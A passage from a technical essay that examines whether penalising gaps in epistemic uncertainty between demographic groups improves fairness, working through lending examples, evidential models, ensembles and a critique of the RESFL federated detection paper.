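| Repaid, out of 20 | Chance when the true rate is 0.6 | Rescaled 95% interval | Contains 0.6? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.7% | 0.46 to 0.54 | no |
| 11 | 16.0% | 0.50 to 0.59 | no |
| 12 | 18.0% | 0.55 to 0.63 | yes |
| 13 | 16.6% | 0.59 to 0.68 | yes |
| 14 | 12.4% | 0.64 to 0.72 | no |

Counts below 10 or above 14 give intervals that miss by more. Coverage is therefore 18.0% + 16.6%, or about 35%, though the bank would still label the interval 95%. The original intervals contain 0.6 when 8 to 16 borrowers repay, which happens 96% of the time.

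The exact figure depends on how the rescaling works. Copying each of the 20 records 25 times also gives a total weight of 502, but it weakens the influence of the prior, which moves the mean slightly. Only the interval for 12 repayments then contains 0.6, and coverage drops to 18%. Statisticians call the result a power posterior, because counting each record η times raises the likelihood to the power η. According to *Semi-Modular Inference* (2020), power posteriors are usually used to make conclusions more robust when the statistical model is wrong; values of η below 1 give the data less influence. In simulations with 1,000 observations, *Calibration-Free Robust Bayesian Inference for Discrete Unnormalized Models* (2026) found that doubling or quadrupling a well-chosen weight on the data led to substantial undercoverage, which was worse for some parameters than for others. The bank's weight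 of 25 is far beyond that range.

Rescaling does not improve the bank's estimate. Over repeated samples of 20 borrowers, the estimate's mean squared error is 0.0100 and its average reported variance is 0.0101, so the variance is a very good guide to the likely error. After rescaling, the reported variance falls to 0.0005, but the error is still 0.0100. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) explains why the variance and the error should match. For a Bayesian model under squared error, the variance of the predictions equals the expected regret, calculated from the model's own distribution. Regret is the model's excess error over the best possible predictor. Narrowing the distribution therefore lowers the expected regret but not the actual regret.

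Log loss resists a penalty that moves 0.7 to 0.8 but not one that changes only the spread, and Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, conclude that there seems to be no loss that rewards an honest spread as log loss rewards honest probabilities. For a yes/no outcome the reason is short. Suppose a model reports a whole distribution over the repayment probability, and its loss depends on that report and on whether the borrower repays. If its actual belief has mean m, it expects repayment with probability m, so its expected loss is

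m × (loss of the report if the borrower repays) + (1 − m) × (loss of the report if not)

The expected loss depends on the mean of the belief but not on its spread. The beliefs (8, 2) and (32, 8) from the earlier evidential example both have a mean of 0.8, so any report that minimises the expected loss under one also minimises it under the other. A loss of this kind therefore can't reward reporting the spread honestly in both cases, and a penalty on the epistemic gap can change the reported spread a lot before the ordinary loss counteracts it.

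More records of the same kind may not remove the uncertainty either. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) constructs a case with two regions. Every training record comes from a region where outcomes are fair coin flips. In the other region, a hidden switch with two settings decides every outcome. One record from that region would reveal the switch's setting, which even a million records from the first region cannot do. A bank that has never lent to people without a credit history could be in a similar position. A penalty could make all ten of its networks agree about these applicants while the bank still had no data on how they repay loans.

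### A penalty that counts as data

*The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models* (Panero, Wit and Scutari, 2026) uses a regression in which the effect of a fairness penalty on uncertainty has an exact formula. The penalty acts on the coefficients of sensitive attributes such as sex and race, limiting how much these attributes influence the prediction. It doesn't compare the groups' uncertainty, but it shows how a term in the loss can change an interval.

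The method first removes everything from the other features that the sensitive attributes can predict linearly. One set of coefficients then captures the whole linear association between the sensitive attributes and the outcome. Penalizing these coefficients is equivalent to giving them a normal prior centred on zero. The penalty weight λ sets the prior's precision (one divided by the variance), so a high λ corresponds to a confident belief that the coefficients are close to zero. With this prior, the posterior (the belief after seeing the data) has a closed form.

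With a single sensitive attribute, coded −1 for half of the n records and 1 for the other half, their formula reduces to

posterior mean = n × (unpenalised estimate)/(n + λ)

posterior variance = σ²/(n + λ)

where σ² is the variance of the noise. The penalty weight stands beside the number of records as if it were a number of records. Suppose n = 100, σ = 1 and the unpenalised estimate is 0.4, with an interval from 0.20 to 0.60. With λ = 300 the estimate falls to 0.1 and the interval runs from 0.00 to 0.20. The interval is as narrow as 400 records would make it, and 300 of those are imaginary borrowers among whom the attribute made no difference. If the true coefficient is 0.4, the interval excludes it.

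The estimate also varies less from one sample to another. In this example, the penalty multiplies every estimate by a quarter, so the standard deviation over repeated samples falls from 0.1 to 0.025. Analysts often measure that variation with a bootstrap, which refits the model on many random resamples of the data. Panero and colleagues warn that, with a bootstrap, shrinkage from the penalty is likely to produce "artificially narrow confidence intervals".

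Their own simulations don't really support the warning. In linear regression, the ordinary bootstrap's 95% intervals had 89% to 94% coverage, but their length was about right and the shortfall came from their location. A version that resampled the regression's residuals produced intervals about 20 times too long. However, the benchmark for length came from refitting the model on fresh samples, so any narrowing that the penalty causes would affect the benchmark too.

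A second effect works in the opposite direction. If a sensitive attribute helps to predict the outcome, shrinking its coefficient leaves part of the outcome unexplained, and that part is treated as noise. This raises σ², which widens the intervals for the other coefficients. In the simulations of Panero and colleagues, these intervals were wider under stricter penalties, while those for the sensitive attributes changed less. (Similarly, closing the gap between the groups with rates of 0.7 and 0.9 raised the average reported variance from 0.15 to 0.16.) The intervals also leave out any uncertainty about the choice of λ. Panero and colleagues conclude that the overall uncertainty moves from estimating the model to selecting it "instead of decreasing".

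Like a prior centred on zero, an uncertainty-gap penalty competes with the recorded outcomes inside one loss, and it can narrow a distribution without records to support the change. But the prior expresses a belief about the world, and the narrower interval is justified if the attribute really has little effect. A penalty on the aleatoric gap can also be read as a belief about the world, in this case that the two groups are about equally predictable. A penalty on the epistemic gap can't be read this way, because it concerns how widely the bank's own beliefs spread. The bank knows that it has 20 records from one group and 500 from the other, so it has no reason to believe that the spreads should be equal.

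### Where a penalty can reduce real error

All of the divergence can in principle be reduced. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination* (2023) similarly divides unfairness into the part that comes from the data distribution and the part that remains because the developer hasn't found the best fair model. When the researchers knew the distribution, the best existing training methods almost eliminated the second part.

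A penalty can help when the reported uncertainty is wrong. Suppose 350 of the bank's 500 borrowers in the larger group repaid, and 18 of the 20 in the smaller one. Ordinary training gives probabilities of 0.7 and 0.9, with reported variances of 0.21 and 0.09. Closing the gap between the variances moves both probabilities to the overall rate, 368/520 or about 0.71. Now suppose the smaller group's true rate is 0.7 and the 18 repayments were luck (18 or more would happen in about 3.5% of samples). The expected log loss on new applicants from that group then falls from 0.765 to 0.611, which is almost the lowest possible.

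If the true rate is 0.9, the same change raises the expected loss from 0.325 to 0.434. The records and the trained model are identical in both cases, so the bank can't tell from these 20 borrowers whether the penalty has corrected overconfidence or made the model underconfident. It would need more outcomes, or some other reason to think that the groups are alike.

A large network can also become overconfident by memorising a small group's records, which gives probabilities near 0 and 1 and a reported variance near zero. A penalty on the aleatoric gap reduces this overconfidence by pushing the probabilities towards 0.5, but it stops when the small group's variance matches the large group's. That is the correct level only if the two groups are equally noisy. Recalibrating the small group's scores against outcomes the network hasn't seen corrects the error more directly, because it uses the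 labels.

#### Sharing information between groups

Moving the smaller group's 0.9 to 0.71 is an example of pooling, in which an estimate for one group borrows from the records of another. Statisticians have worked out when this pays. Fairall and Glinnan (2026), in *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models*, consider an estimate that gives weight w to the group's own data and 1 − w to some fixed value outside it. Write v for the sampling variance of the group's own estimate and d for the distance between the group's true value and the outside value. Then

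mean squared error = w²v + (1 − w)²d²

The error is v if the estimate uses only the group's own data (w = 1) and d² if it uses only the outside value (w = 0), so complete pooling helps exactly when d² is less than v. For 20 records and a true rate of 0.6, v is 0.6 × 0.4/20 = 0.012, so the outside rate must be within 11 percentage points of the group's true rate. With 500 records, the limit is about 2 points.

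| Records in the group (true rate 0.6) | Outside rate | Error, own data only | Error, half and half | Error, outside rate only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.7 | 0.0120 | 0.0055 | 0.0100 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 0.0120 | 0.0255 | 0.0900 |
| 500 | 0.7 | 0.0005 | 0.0026 | 0.0100 |

Averaging the 20-record estimate equally with a similar group's estimate cuts its error by more than half. Averaging it with a dissimilar group's estimate doubles the error, and the estimate for a group with 500 records gets worse even when averaged with the similar group's. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) describes the same trade-off for a penalty weight. A weight of zero gives noisy estimates for each subgroup, a very large weight gives every subgroup the same biased estimate, and the error is typically lowest in between.

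*To Pool or Not To Pool* (Cousins, Kumar and Venkatasubramanian, 2024) compared a separate model for each group with a single model trained to keep a combined measure of all the groups' losses low. The data was artificial, with 15 features and three groups that supplied 75%, 20% and 5% of the records. The same features mattered in each group, but with different strengths. The shared model almost always had a lower loss on new cases from the two smaller groups. The smallest group did better with its own model only once it had about 1,640 records.

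The improvement comes from restricting the choice of model. A model that must also work for thousands of other people has less freedom to fit the peculiarities of a few. In a related example, Cousins and colleagues measured that freedom by how closely the available models could match random noise. Requiring good performance on the other groups lowered the measure from 0.183 to 0.135 for a group with 500 records, but only from 0.047 to 0.046 for a group with 6,500.

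These results support sharing between groups, but an uncertainty-gap penalty is an indirect way to achieve it. The objective in the experiment used every group's labels, whereas the gap penalty compares only amounts of uncertainty. Repayment rates of 0.3 and 0.7 have the same variance, so two groups with those rates would have a gap of zero and would share nothing.

#### Shifting effort to a badly fitted group

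A penalty can also direct a model's limited capacity to a group that it fits poorly. In the earlier example, 70% of applicants repay overall, but the rate is 90% for those with steady jobs and 50% for those with irregular work. Suppose that the bank has recorded the type of job, that the smaller group has 10 borrowers of each type, and that the model predicts 0.7 for all 20. Learning the difference would lower the group's log loss from 0.611 to 0.509. This would lower the average loss over all 520 borrowers by only 0.004, so a small model may use its capacity elsewhere.

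If this group is the less certain one, a penalty on the aleatoric gap rewards the model for learning the difference, which cuts the group's reported variance from 0.21 to 0.17. But the model could also cut the variance to 0.17 by giving all 20 borrowers a probability of 0.78, which would raise the group's log loss to 0.630. The penalty is the same for both solutions because its gradient contains no labels, so only the log loss favours the solution in which the model has learned the difference.

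A penalty that uses the labels avoids this ambiguity. *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (2026) finds the demographic group with the worst true or false positive rates and adds a term that separates that group's positive cases more clearly from its negative ones. A model can't reduce this term by becoming more confident about everyone in the group.

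#### Checking where a gain comes from

When a fairness penalty raises accuracy, it may be compensating for a simpler problem that the developer could have fixed directly. *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (2026) reports an experiment in which the proportions of the groups in the training data differed from those the model would meet in use. A model trained with a fairness constraint was 1.4 percentage points more accurate than one trained normally. The constraint had in effect changed how much each group counted. When the researchers corrected the proportions instead, the model trained without the constraint was 1.3 points more accurate than the constrained one. A fair test of an uncertainty-gap penalty would likewise compare it with re-weighting the groups and with recalibrating the scores.

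Scarce data limits the benefits too. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) applied a fairness penalty to a model trained on about 5,000 COMPAS records. It suggests that the penalty was less effective where dividing people by age, sex and ethnicity left few records in a subgroup. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared ordinary training with three fairness penalties, also on COMPAS. With every method, unfairness was greater on new cases than on the training records, and the difference was largest when the training set was small.

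## Does reported uncertainty follow the amount of data to begin with?

A developer who penalises a gap in epistemic uncertainty between groups usually assumes that the gap comes from a shortage of data. That assumption makes sense only if the uncertainty estimate responds to the number of records without the penalty. If a model would report the same uncertainty with 20 records as with 500, the gap comes from something else, and the penalty acts on that instead.

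In *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty*, Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024) state the principle that adding records to a training set should never raise epistemic uncertainty. They measure epistemic uncertainty by mutual information, which is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual models' predictions. This quantity plays the same role as the variance between models.

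Taken literally, the principle is too strict, because one surprising record can raise uncertainty for good reason. If ten borrowers out of ten have repaid, a bank that starts from a uniform prior holds the belief (11, 1), with a variance of 0.0059. If the next borrower defaults, the variance rises to 0.0093. But the bank thinks a default is unlikely, so the variance it expects after the next outcome is 0.0054, lower than before. Fellaji and colleagues prove that mutual information also does not rise on average when the Bayesian calculation is exact. The expected fall equals the information that one new outcome gives about another, which can't be negative.

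They also give a case in which the principle always holds. In a Bayesian linear regression with k uncorrelated, standardised features, noise variance σ² and prior variance σ₀² for each coefficient,

epistemic uncertainty = k / (1/σ₀² + n/σ²)

With five features and both variances equal to 1, this is 0.24 for 20 records and 0.01 for 500. Neural networks only approximate the Bayesian calculation, so we need to test whether their uncertainty also falls as the amount of data grows.

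### Evidential models

The usual loss for an evidential model averages log loss over the model's whole distribution, then adds a regularisation term, which pulls the model towards a simple default. Here the term is r times a measure of how far the distribution has moved from the uniform one. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, prove that several published losses amount to this one and work out where it is lowest. For a yes/no outcome with probability q, training aims at

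a = 1 + q/r and b = 1 + (1 − q)/r

The number of records appears nowhere. With r = 0.01, a group in which 60% repay gets (61, 41) whether the bank has 20 records or 500. (The proof assumes unlimited data. With few records and identical files, the recorded share takes the place of q.)

This is because the loss is an average over records. For any given distribution, 20 records and 500 records with the same share of repayments have the same average loss, so the same distribution is best for both. A Bayesian calculation would add up the log losses and count the regularisation term once, which is equivalent to setting r = 1/n. Setting r to 1/20 gives (13, 9), the correct belief after 12 repayments out of 20, and 1/500 gives (301, 201), the correct belief after 300 out of 500. But a single model has a single r, so it can't be right about both groups.

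Such a model's reported epistemic uncertainty can still differ between groups. With r = 0.01 and repayment rates of 0.7 and 0.9, the variances are 0.0021 and 0.0009, a ratio of 2.2. This gap comes entirely from the difference in noise and would remain even if the bank had a million records from each group.

Shen and colleagues found much the same in experiments. They trained evidential models on samples of increasing size and measured the average epistemic uncertainty on held-out cases. Accuracy rose with sample size, but epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant. The reported aleatoric uncertainty changed with r, although the noise in the data was the same.

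*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) compared the uncertainty reported by evidential models with a more direct measure. For each of three sizes (100, 500 and 1,000 records), the researchers drew 100 training sets from an artificial problem with a known answer, trained an ordinary network on each, and used the spread of the predictions as the reference. Without regularisation, one common type of evidential model became almost completely certain. Regularisation widened its intervals, but they still differed a lot from the reference, especially where there was no data. Jürgens and colleagues call the reported uncertainty "tightly bound" to the regularisation strength, which in effect sets a total budget of uncertainty for the training records.

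A second type of evidential model is trained on the log loss of its average prediction, so many amounts of evidence fit equally well, as with the scaled evidence in the earlier example. Jürgens and colleagues trained this type 40 times on the same 1,000 records, and the amount of evidence varied widely from run to run.

### Ensembles and dropout

Fellaji and colleagues tested a wider range of methods on three sets of small images: handwritten digits, house numbers and ten kinds of object. They enlarged the training set in steps from 0.5% of the available records to all of them, keeping the earlier records each time. They tested evidential models, ensembles of ten networks, and dropout, which switches off random parts of one network to get several predictions. They also tested dropout with label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less certain labels. The table gives the share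 of these steps at which average epistemic uncertainty fell.

| Method | Digits | House numbers | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 100% | 88% | 42% |
| Dropout | 100% | 92% | 77% |
| Dropout with label smoothing | 78% | 55% | 38% |
| Evidential model | 92% | 88% | 92% |
| Conflictual ensemble | 100% | 97% | 98% |

The table counts only the direction of each change, so a tiny fall in uncertainty scores as well as a large one. The evidential models' high scores therefore need not contradict Shen and colleagues. Even a model with a fixed amount of evidence should show a small fall, because more data makes its predictions sharper, and sharper predictions have a lower variance, as with the rates of 0.7 and 0.9 above.

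The failures were worst when data was very scarce, which matters most for a small group. Several methods then reported abnormally low epistemic uncertainty. Fellaji and colleagues explain that, with so little data, regularisation dominates and pulls all the predictions towards the same default, so the predictions agree. They also found that larger networks reported less epistemic uncertainty, although a more flexible model should report more. The four standard methods showed the expected increase in at most 17% of comparisons. A developer could therefore lower the reported epistemic uncertainty just by choosing a larger network.

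The proposed remedy, the conflictual ensemble, gives each network a slight preference for a different answer, as if its training data included one invented example of that answer for every 20 real ones. When data is scarce, these preferences make the networks disagree. The method had the best results in the table without losing accuracy, though only with fairly small networks.

Jiménez and colleagues later compared eight methods against retraining on fresh datasets, using their artificial curve and 100 or 500 training records. If the 100-record and 500-record columns below represent two groups that differ only in their number of records, the last column shows the epistemic ratio each method would report.

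| Method | 100 records | 500 records | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (retraining) | 0.041 | 0.013 | 3.2 |
| Variational Bayesian network | 0.079 | 0.009 | 8.8 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 0.006 | 0.003 | 2.0 |
| Ordinary ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 | 1.8 |
| Dropout | 0.009 | 0.008 | 1.1 |
| Evidential model | 0.003 | 0.013 | 0.2 |

The ensembles' reported uncertainty changed in the right direction but by too little, and dropout's hardly changed. The evidential model's uncertainty changed in the wrong direction, so it would have reported more uncertainty about the group with more data. These figures are averages of five runs, and in some cases the runs varied by as much as the average itself, so small differences mean little. Two other Bayesian approximations gave values above 2 with 100 records. Jiménez and colleagues attribute such high values to a failure to learn the problem, and don't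 count them as a correct measure of ignorance.

### What variance leaves out

Even the reference measures only variance. A model's expected squared error in estimating the true average also includes its squared bias, the squared distance between its typical prediction and the truth. Jiménez and colleagues argue that bias belongs to epistemic uncertainty too, because a better model or more data could remove it, and that methods based on disagreement can't detect it. Regularisation makes this problem worse because it makes a model respond less to its particular training set, which lowers the variance and raises the bias.

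Consider a bank that predicts how much each borrower will repay, in thousands of dollars. The true average is 5 in a group with 20 records and 8 in a group with 500, and individual amounts vary around those averages with a variance of 4. Regularisation pulls each group's estimate towards 8 with the weight of k imaginary records, so that

estimate = (sum of the n recorded amounts + 8k) / (n + k)

variance of the estimate = 4n / (n + k)²

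| k | Small group: typical estimate | Small group: variance | Small group: squared bias | Large group: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 0.2000 | 0 | 0.0080 |
| 20 | 6.5 | 0.0500 | 2.25 | 0.0074 |
| 100 | 7.5 | 0.0056 | 6.25 | 0.0056 |

Without regularisation, the small group's variance is 25 times the large group's, which correctly reflects the numbers of records. At k = 100 the two variances are equal, so a bank that measured them perfectly would find no epistemic gap, even though nobody had added a penalty. Its estimate would typically be $2,500 too high for the small group and right on average for the large group.

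The missing error appears in the noise estimate, as it did for the ensemble that smoothed over the wiggles. Jiménez and colleagues give the expected estimate as the true noise plus the squared distance between the true and predicted averages. For the small group at k = 100, that is 4 + 6.25 = 10.25, so the bank would conclude that these borrowers are far less predictable than they are.

Bias was large in their experiment as well. With 100 records, the ordinary ensemble's average bias was 0.147, so its average squared bias was at least 0.022, about three times its reported variance. More data lowered the reported variance even in the part of the curve the networks still got wrong. An estimate can therefore satisfy the data principle and still miss most of the error. Jiménez and colleagues advise treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds and checking for bias separately, on held-out data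 or with expert knowledge.

### Newer evidential and possibilistic methods

Pandey, Choi and Yu (2025) describe a different fault in *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models*. When an evidential model assigns no evidence to any answer, the gradient of its loss is zero, so it learns nothing from that example. They trained such a model on just four handwritten digits. It learned two, but its evidence for the other two stayed near zero even though every training pass included their labels. A model can therefore report maximal uncertainty about examples in its training data.

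Pandey and colleagues add a term that raises the evidence for the correct answer when total evidence is low. On photographs of 100 kinds of object, with strong regularisation, accuracy was about 70% with the term and 34.3% without it. The model without the term had the lower calibration error (1.6% against 26.4%) because its predictions had become nearly uniform. They call their work "orthogonal" to the question of whether evidential uncertainty is reliable, and the uncertainty they report still changes with the strength of regularisation.

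In *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning*, Ni, Houssineau and colleagues (2026) replace probabilities with degrees of possibility, which don't have to sum to 1; the most plausible option gets the value 1. A setting of the network's parameters is more plausible the better it fits the data, and a prediction is as plausible as the best-fitting setting that produces it. A single network then learns to approximate these values. As the training data for the same 100 kinds of object increased, their method's epistemic uncertainty fell steadily. The evidential baseline's uncertainty rose at some points, and its accuracy dropped at 5,000 records.

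This is the best evidence so far that a single network's reported uncertainty can fall as data grows, but it depends on an assumption that suits photographs better than loans. To make the calculation feasible, Ni and colleagues assume that the network can fit any one example without affecting the rest. They note that this can fail when identical inputs have different labels, which they consider rare. This is common in lending, where one of two applicants with the same file may repay and the other default. Their loss is also an average over records with a fixed regularisation strength, so the copying argument applies to it too. The fall they measured probably comes from how the network generalises between different images, and it might not appear among borrowers with identical files.

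### Which estimates come out best

The bank's simplest case separates the methods clearly. Let all the files within each group be identical, let 60% of each group repay, and let every network fit the recorded outcomes as well as its loss allows. The variances are then:

| Method | 20 records | 500 records | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Bayesian calculation | 0.0105 | 0.0005 | 22 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 0.0120 | 0.0005 | 25 |
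| Evidential model, r = 0.01 | 0.0023 | 0.0023 | 1 |
| Conflictual ensemble of two | 0.0006 | 0.0006 | 1 |
| Ordinary ensemble | 0 | 0 | undefined |

The ordinary ensemble reports no uncertainty because all its members learn the same rate, 0.6. The conflictual ensemble's members always differ by about 5 percentage points because the number of invented examples is proportional to the number of real ones. Only the exact calculation and the bootstrap give uncertainties that reflect one group having 25 times as many records as the other. Real records differ from one another, so in practice the other methods' uncertainty often varies with the amount of data too, but how it varies depends on the network and the problem.

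An exact Bayesian calculation is best when the model is simple enough to allow it and its assumptions are sound. For large networks, retraining on separate sets of records measures variance most directly, but it needs a lot of data. Jiménez and colleagues did this by splitting a real dataset into 100 parts of 12,067 records each, which isn't feasible with 20 borrowers. The bootstrap is the practical substitute, although it gave only about a seventh of the reference variance on their curve with 100 records. Shen and colleagues recommend training several networks on random subsets of the data, then training one evidential network to reproduce their spread. This gave some of the best results in their tests but took more computing.

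### Ranking cases without getting the size right

Many uses of epistemic uncertainty, such as detecting inputs unlike the training data or choosing which cases a person should check, require only that the more doubtful cases score higher. Jürgens and colleagues suggest that this is why evidential models do well on such tasks even though the size of their uncertainty has no quantitative meaning. Shen and colleagues also accept these models for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

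The results support this defence. An estimate that follows the amount of data poorly can still be very good at finding mistakes. Pandey and colleagues' model was right on 76.0% of all test photographs, but on 99.6% of the tenth it was most confident about. In Fellaji and colleagues' experiments, ordinary ensembles were the best of the five methods at separating wrong predictions from right ones on all three image sets, including the one where their uncertainty fell at only 42% of the steps.

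An uncertainty gap, however, compares group averages, which depend on the size of the uncertainties as well as their order. For example, two applicants from one group might have variances of 0.01 and 0.09, and two from another group 0.04 each. The group averages are 0.05 and 0.04, a ratio of 1.25. If the developer reports standard deviations instead, the figures become 0.1 and 0.3 for the first group and 0.2 each for the second. The applicants stay in the same order, but both averages are now 0.2, so there is no gap.

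## What happened when uncertainty gaps were put into training?

*RESFL* (Wasif, Moore and Cho), published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, made the uncertainty gap between demographic groups part of the training of a detector, a network that finds people in photographs. The detector was trained by federated learning, in which several participants (clients) train a shared model without sharing their data. Each of the four clients held 8,000 photographs from FACET, a dataset that records each person's apparent skin tone on a ten-point scale. In each of 100 rounds, a server sent the current model to the clients, each client trained it on its own photographs, and the server combined their changes into a new model.

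### How the gap enters the training

The detector is an evidential model, so every detection comes with a total amount of evidence. Each client averages this total for each skin tone and takes the reciprocal, u, as that group's epistemic uncertainty. The uncertainty fairness metric (UFM) is then

UFM = (largest u − smallest u) / (average u)

If two groups have evidence totals of 10 and 40, like (8, 2) and (32, 8) in the earlier example, their values of u are 0.1 and 0.025, and the metric is 0.075/0.0625 = 1.2. If training multiplies the smaller total by four, the metric falls to zero.

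The metric also reflects missed detections, not only uncertainty. A photograph in which the detector finds nobody counts as zero evidence, so a group that the detector often misses gets a lower average. Suppose that every detection carries 40 units of evidence, and that the detector finds nobody in 30% of the photographs of one group and 10% of those of another. The averages are 28 and 36 and the metric is 0.25, although the detector's uncertainty is the same for everyone it finds. Because it counts misses, the metric depends partly on the labels, unlike the penalties on the bank's model.

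The server weights each client's changes in proportion to exp(−β × UFM), where UFM is the client's metric and the researchers set β to 2. Four clients with metrics of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 would get weights of 41%, 28%, 19% and 12%. A model with almost no evidence about anyone could score a perfect zero, so the server gives hardly any weight to a client whose detection precision falls below a fixed floor.

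Each client's training loss contains an uncertainty term as well:

loss = task loss + λ_priv × privacy term + λ_fair × uncertainty term

The privacy term trains the network to hide people's skin tone from a second network that tries to guess it. The paper describes the uncertainty term as a way to reduce disparity between groups but gives no formula for it. It could be the metric itself, or a regularisation term whose formula appears in an earlier version of the paper. That regularisation term uses the labels to penalise evidence for wrong answers and doesn't compare groups. So training certainly used the gap to weight clients, but may not have used it to compute the gradients.

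### What improved, and which part improved it

The comparison is with plain averaging, in which the clients train an ordinary detector and the server weights them equally.

| | Plain averaging | RESFL |
|---|---|---|
| Detection precision (higher is better) | 0.638 | 0.665 |
| Gap in true positive rates | 0.236 | 0.196 |
| Disparate impact deviation | 0.216 | 0.229 |
| Average of the two gaps | 0.226 | 0.212 |

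The gap between groups in true positive rate, the share of people in a group whom the detector finds, fell by 17%. Disparate impact, the ratio of the groups' rates of favourable outcomes, moved slightly further from 1. Over three runs, plain averaging's figures had standard deviations of 0.006 or 0.007, so the fall in the true positive rate gap is well outside the noise, and the change in disparate impact is about twice the noise. A chart of precision by skin tone also shows RESFL performing more evenly than plain averaging, which does worse on darker skin.

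RESFL improves detection over plain averaging, but the two methods differ in four ways: the evidential output, the privacy term, the uncertainty term and the client weights. The researchers varied β alone, which separates the effect of the client weights from the other three.

| β | Detection precision | Average of the two gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (equal weights) | 0.671 | 0.252 |
| 0.5 | 0.669 | 0.236 |
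| 1 | 0.667 | 0.223 |
| 2 | 0.665 | 0.212 |
| 4 | 0.657 | 0.209 |

With equal weights, the other three changes together raised precision from 0.638 to 0.671 but increased the average gap from 0.226 to 0.252. Adding the client weights then reduced the gap to 0.212 and lowered precision slightly. If these figures are right, all of the gain in fairness came from the weights, and the term in the loss either did not help or was outweighed by the other changes.

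The steady fall is surprising because every client had the same mix of skin tones, so their metrics should have been similar. For example, with metrics of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, the weights would range only from 20% to 30%. The paper's earlier version also used 1/(1 + UFM) instead of the exponential to calculate the weights, yet it reports the same results for RESFL to four decimal places.

The test of the penalty weight is harder to read still. These are all the settings the researchers report:

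| λ_fair | λ_priv | Detection precision | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.586 | 0.285 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.606 | 0.346 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.263 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.584 | 0.415 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.595 | 0.251 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.643 | 0.314 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.665 | 0.196 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.628 | 0.206 |

The table lists one setting twice, with results that differ by 0.152. That difference is larger than the effect of raising λ_fair from 0 to 1 with the privacy weight held at 1, and nearly four times the improvement over plain averaging. The two best results come from settings with little or no privacy term. The table can't show what the uncertainty term does by itself, because no run has both weights at zero and the only run without the uncertainty term has the privacy term at full strength.

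Results on other data are mixed. In a driving simulator with clear weather, precision rose from 0.395 to 0.462, but the gap in true positive rates hardly moved (0.245 and 0.243). On the Adult census data, the average of the two fairness gaps fell from 0.319 to 0.232. A repeat of the Adult experiment used a metric that ignored demographic groups and compared the most uncertain records with the least uncertain ones. The average gap was 0.251, which is 78% of the improvement, so most of the benefit on Adult evidently doesn't require equal uncertainty between demographic groups.

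The largest gains on FACET came when the researchers gave the four clients different mixes of skin tones. In that setting, the average gap was 0.389 with plain averaging and 0.239 with RESFL, which also had higher precision. This fits the idea that the client weights produce the gains, since clients' metrics differ more when their data differ more.

But the same rule could do harm with a more extreme split. Suppose one branch of the bank holds 480 records from the larger group and all 20 from the smaller, while another branch holds records from the larger group only. If evidence follows the number of records, the first branch has totals of 482 and 22 and a metric of 1.83. The second has only one group, so it has no gap. With β = 2, the only branch with records from the smaller group gets 2.5% of the weight. In the experiment, a skin tone's share of a client's data typically ranged from about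 2% to 26%, so it did not test a case like this.

The paper doesn't report the uncertainty. It has no table of the metric before and after training, of the evidence for each skin tone, or of calibration by group. Its results show that the detector found people more evenly on FACET, but not whether the uncertainty gap closed or whether the remaining uncertainty was accurate. The privacy term does make it harder to scale up one group's evidence alone, because it works against the network distinguishing the groups.

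### Does a smaller gap tighten the bound?

The theoretical case for the metric in *RESFL* starts from a standard result about learning from samples. With probability at least 1 − δ, a group's expected loss on new cases is no higher than

training loss + C√(ln(1/δ)/n)

where n is the group's number of records and C is a constant. The second term is a margin for having seen only a sample, and it shrinks as the records accumulate. The researchers then assume that epistemic uncertainty is roughly 1 divided by the number of records times the signal-to-noise ratio of the data. This lets uncertainty stand in for 1/n, and they conclude that minimising the metric tightens and balances the groups' bounds.

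The substitution works for the bank's exact Bayesian calculation, in which evidence is the number of records plus two. Taking C as 1 and δ as 0.05, the margins are:

| | Records | Evidence | Margin from records | Margin from evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small group, before training on the metric | 20 | 22 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Small group, after | 20 | 502 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| Large group, before and after | 500 | 502 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

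Training on the metric reduced it from 1.83 to zero and cut the small group's margin, as calculated from evidence, to about a fifth of what it was. But the theorem depends on the number of records, which is still 20, so the guaranteed margin is still 0.39. The argument needs evidence to track the number of records, and minimising the metric rewards the model for breaking that link, which is weak from the start in many evidential models. The metric could also reach zero if the large group's evidence fell to 22. Both margins calculated from evidence would then be 0.37, equal but no tighter.

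In a related argument, an earlier version of the paper calculates the uncertainty about a group's average exactly and points out that groups with similar amounts and quality of data will have similar uncertainty. That is correct, but groups with similar reported uncertainty don't necessarily have similar data.

The earlier version then drops the term with the number of records and bounds the difference between two groups' losses by a constant times √(UFM × average u). Under this bound, the losses must be equal when UFM is zero. That is hard to believe given Kuzucu and colleagues' results on D-Vlog, where their model was much less accurate for women than for men despite equal average uncertainty. Their model was Bayesian, not evidential, but neither kind of network guarantees that groups with equal uncertainty have equal error.

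### Closing a performance gap can damage the uncertainty

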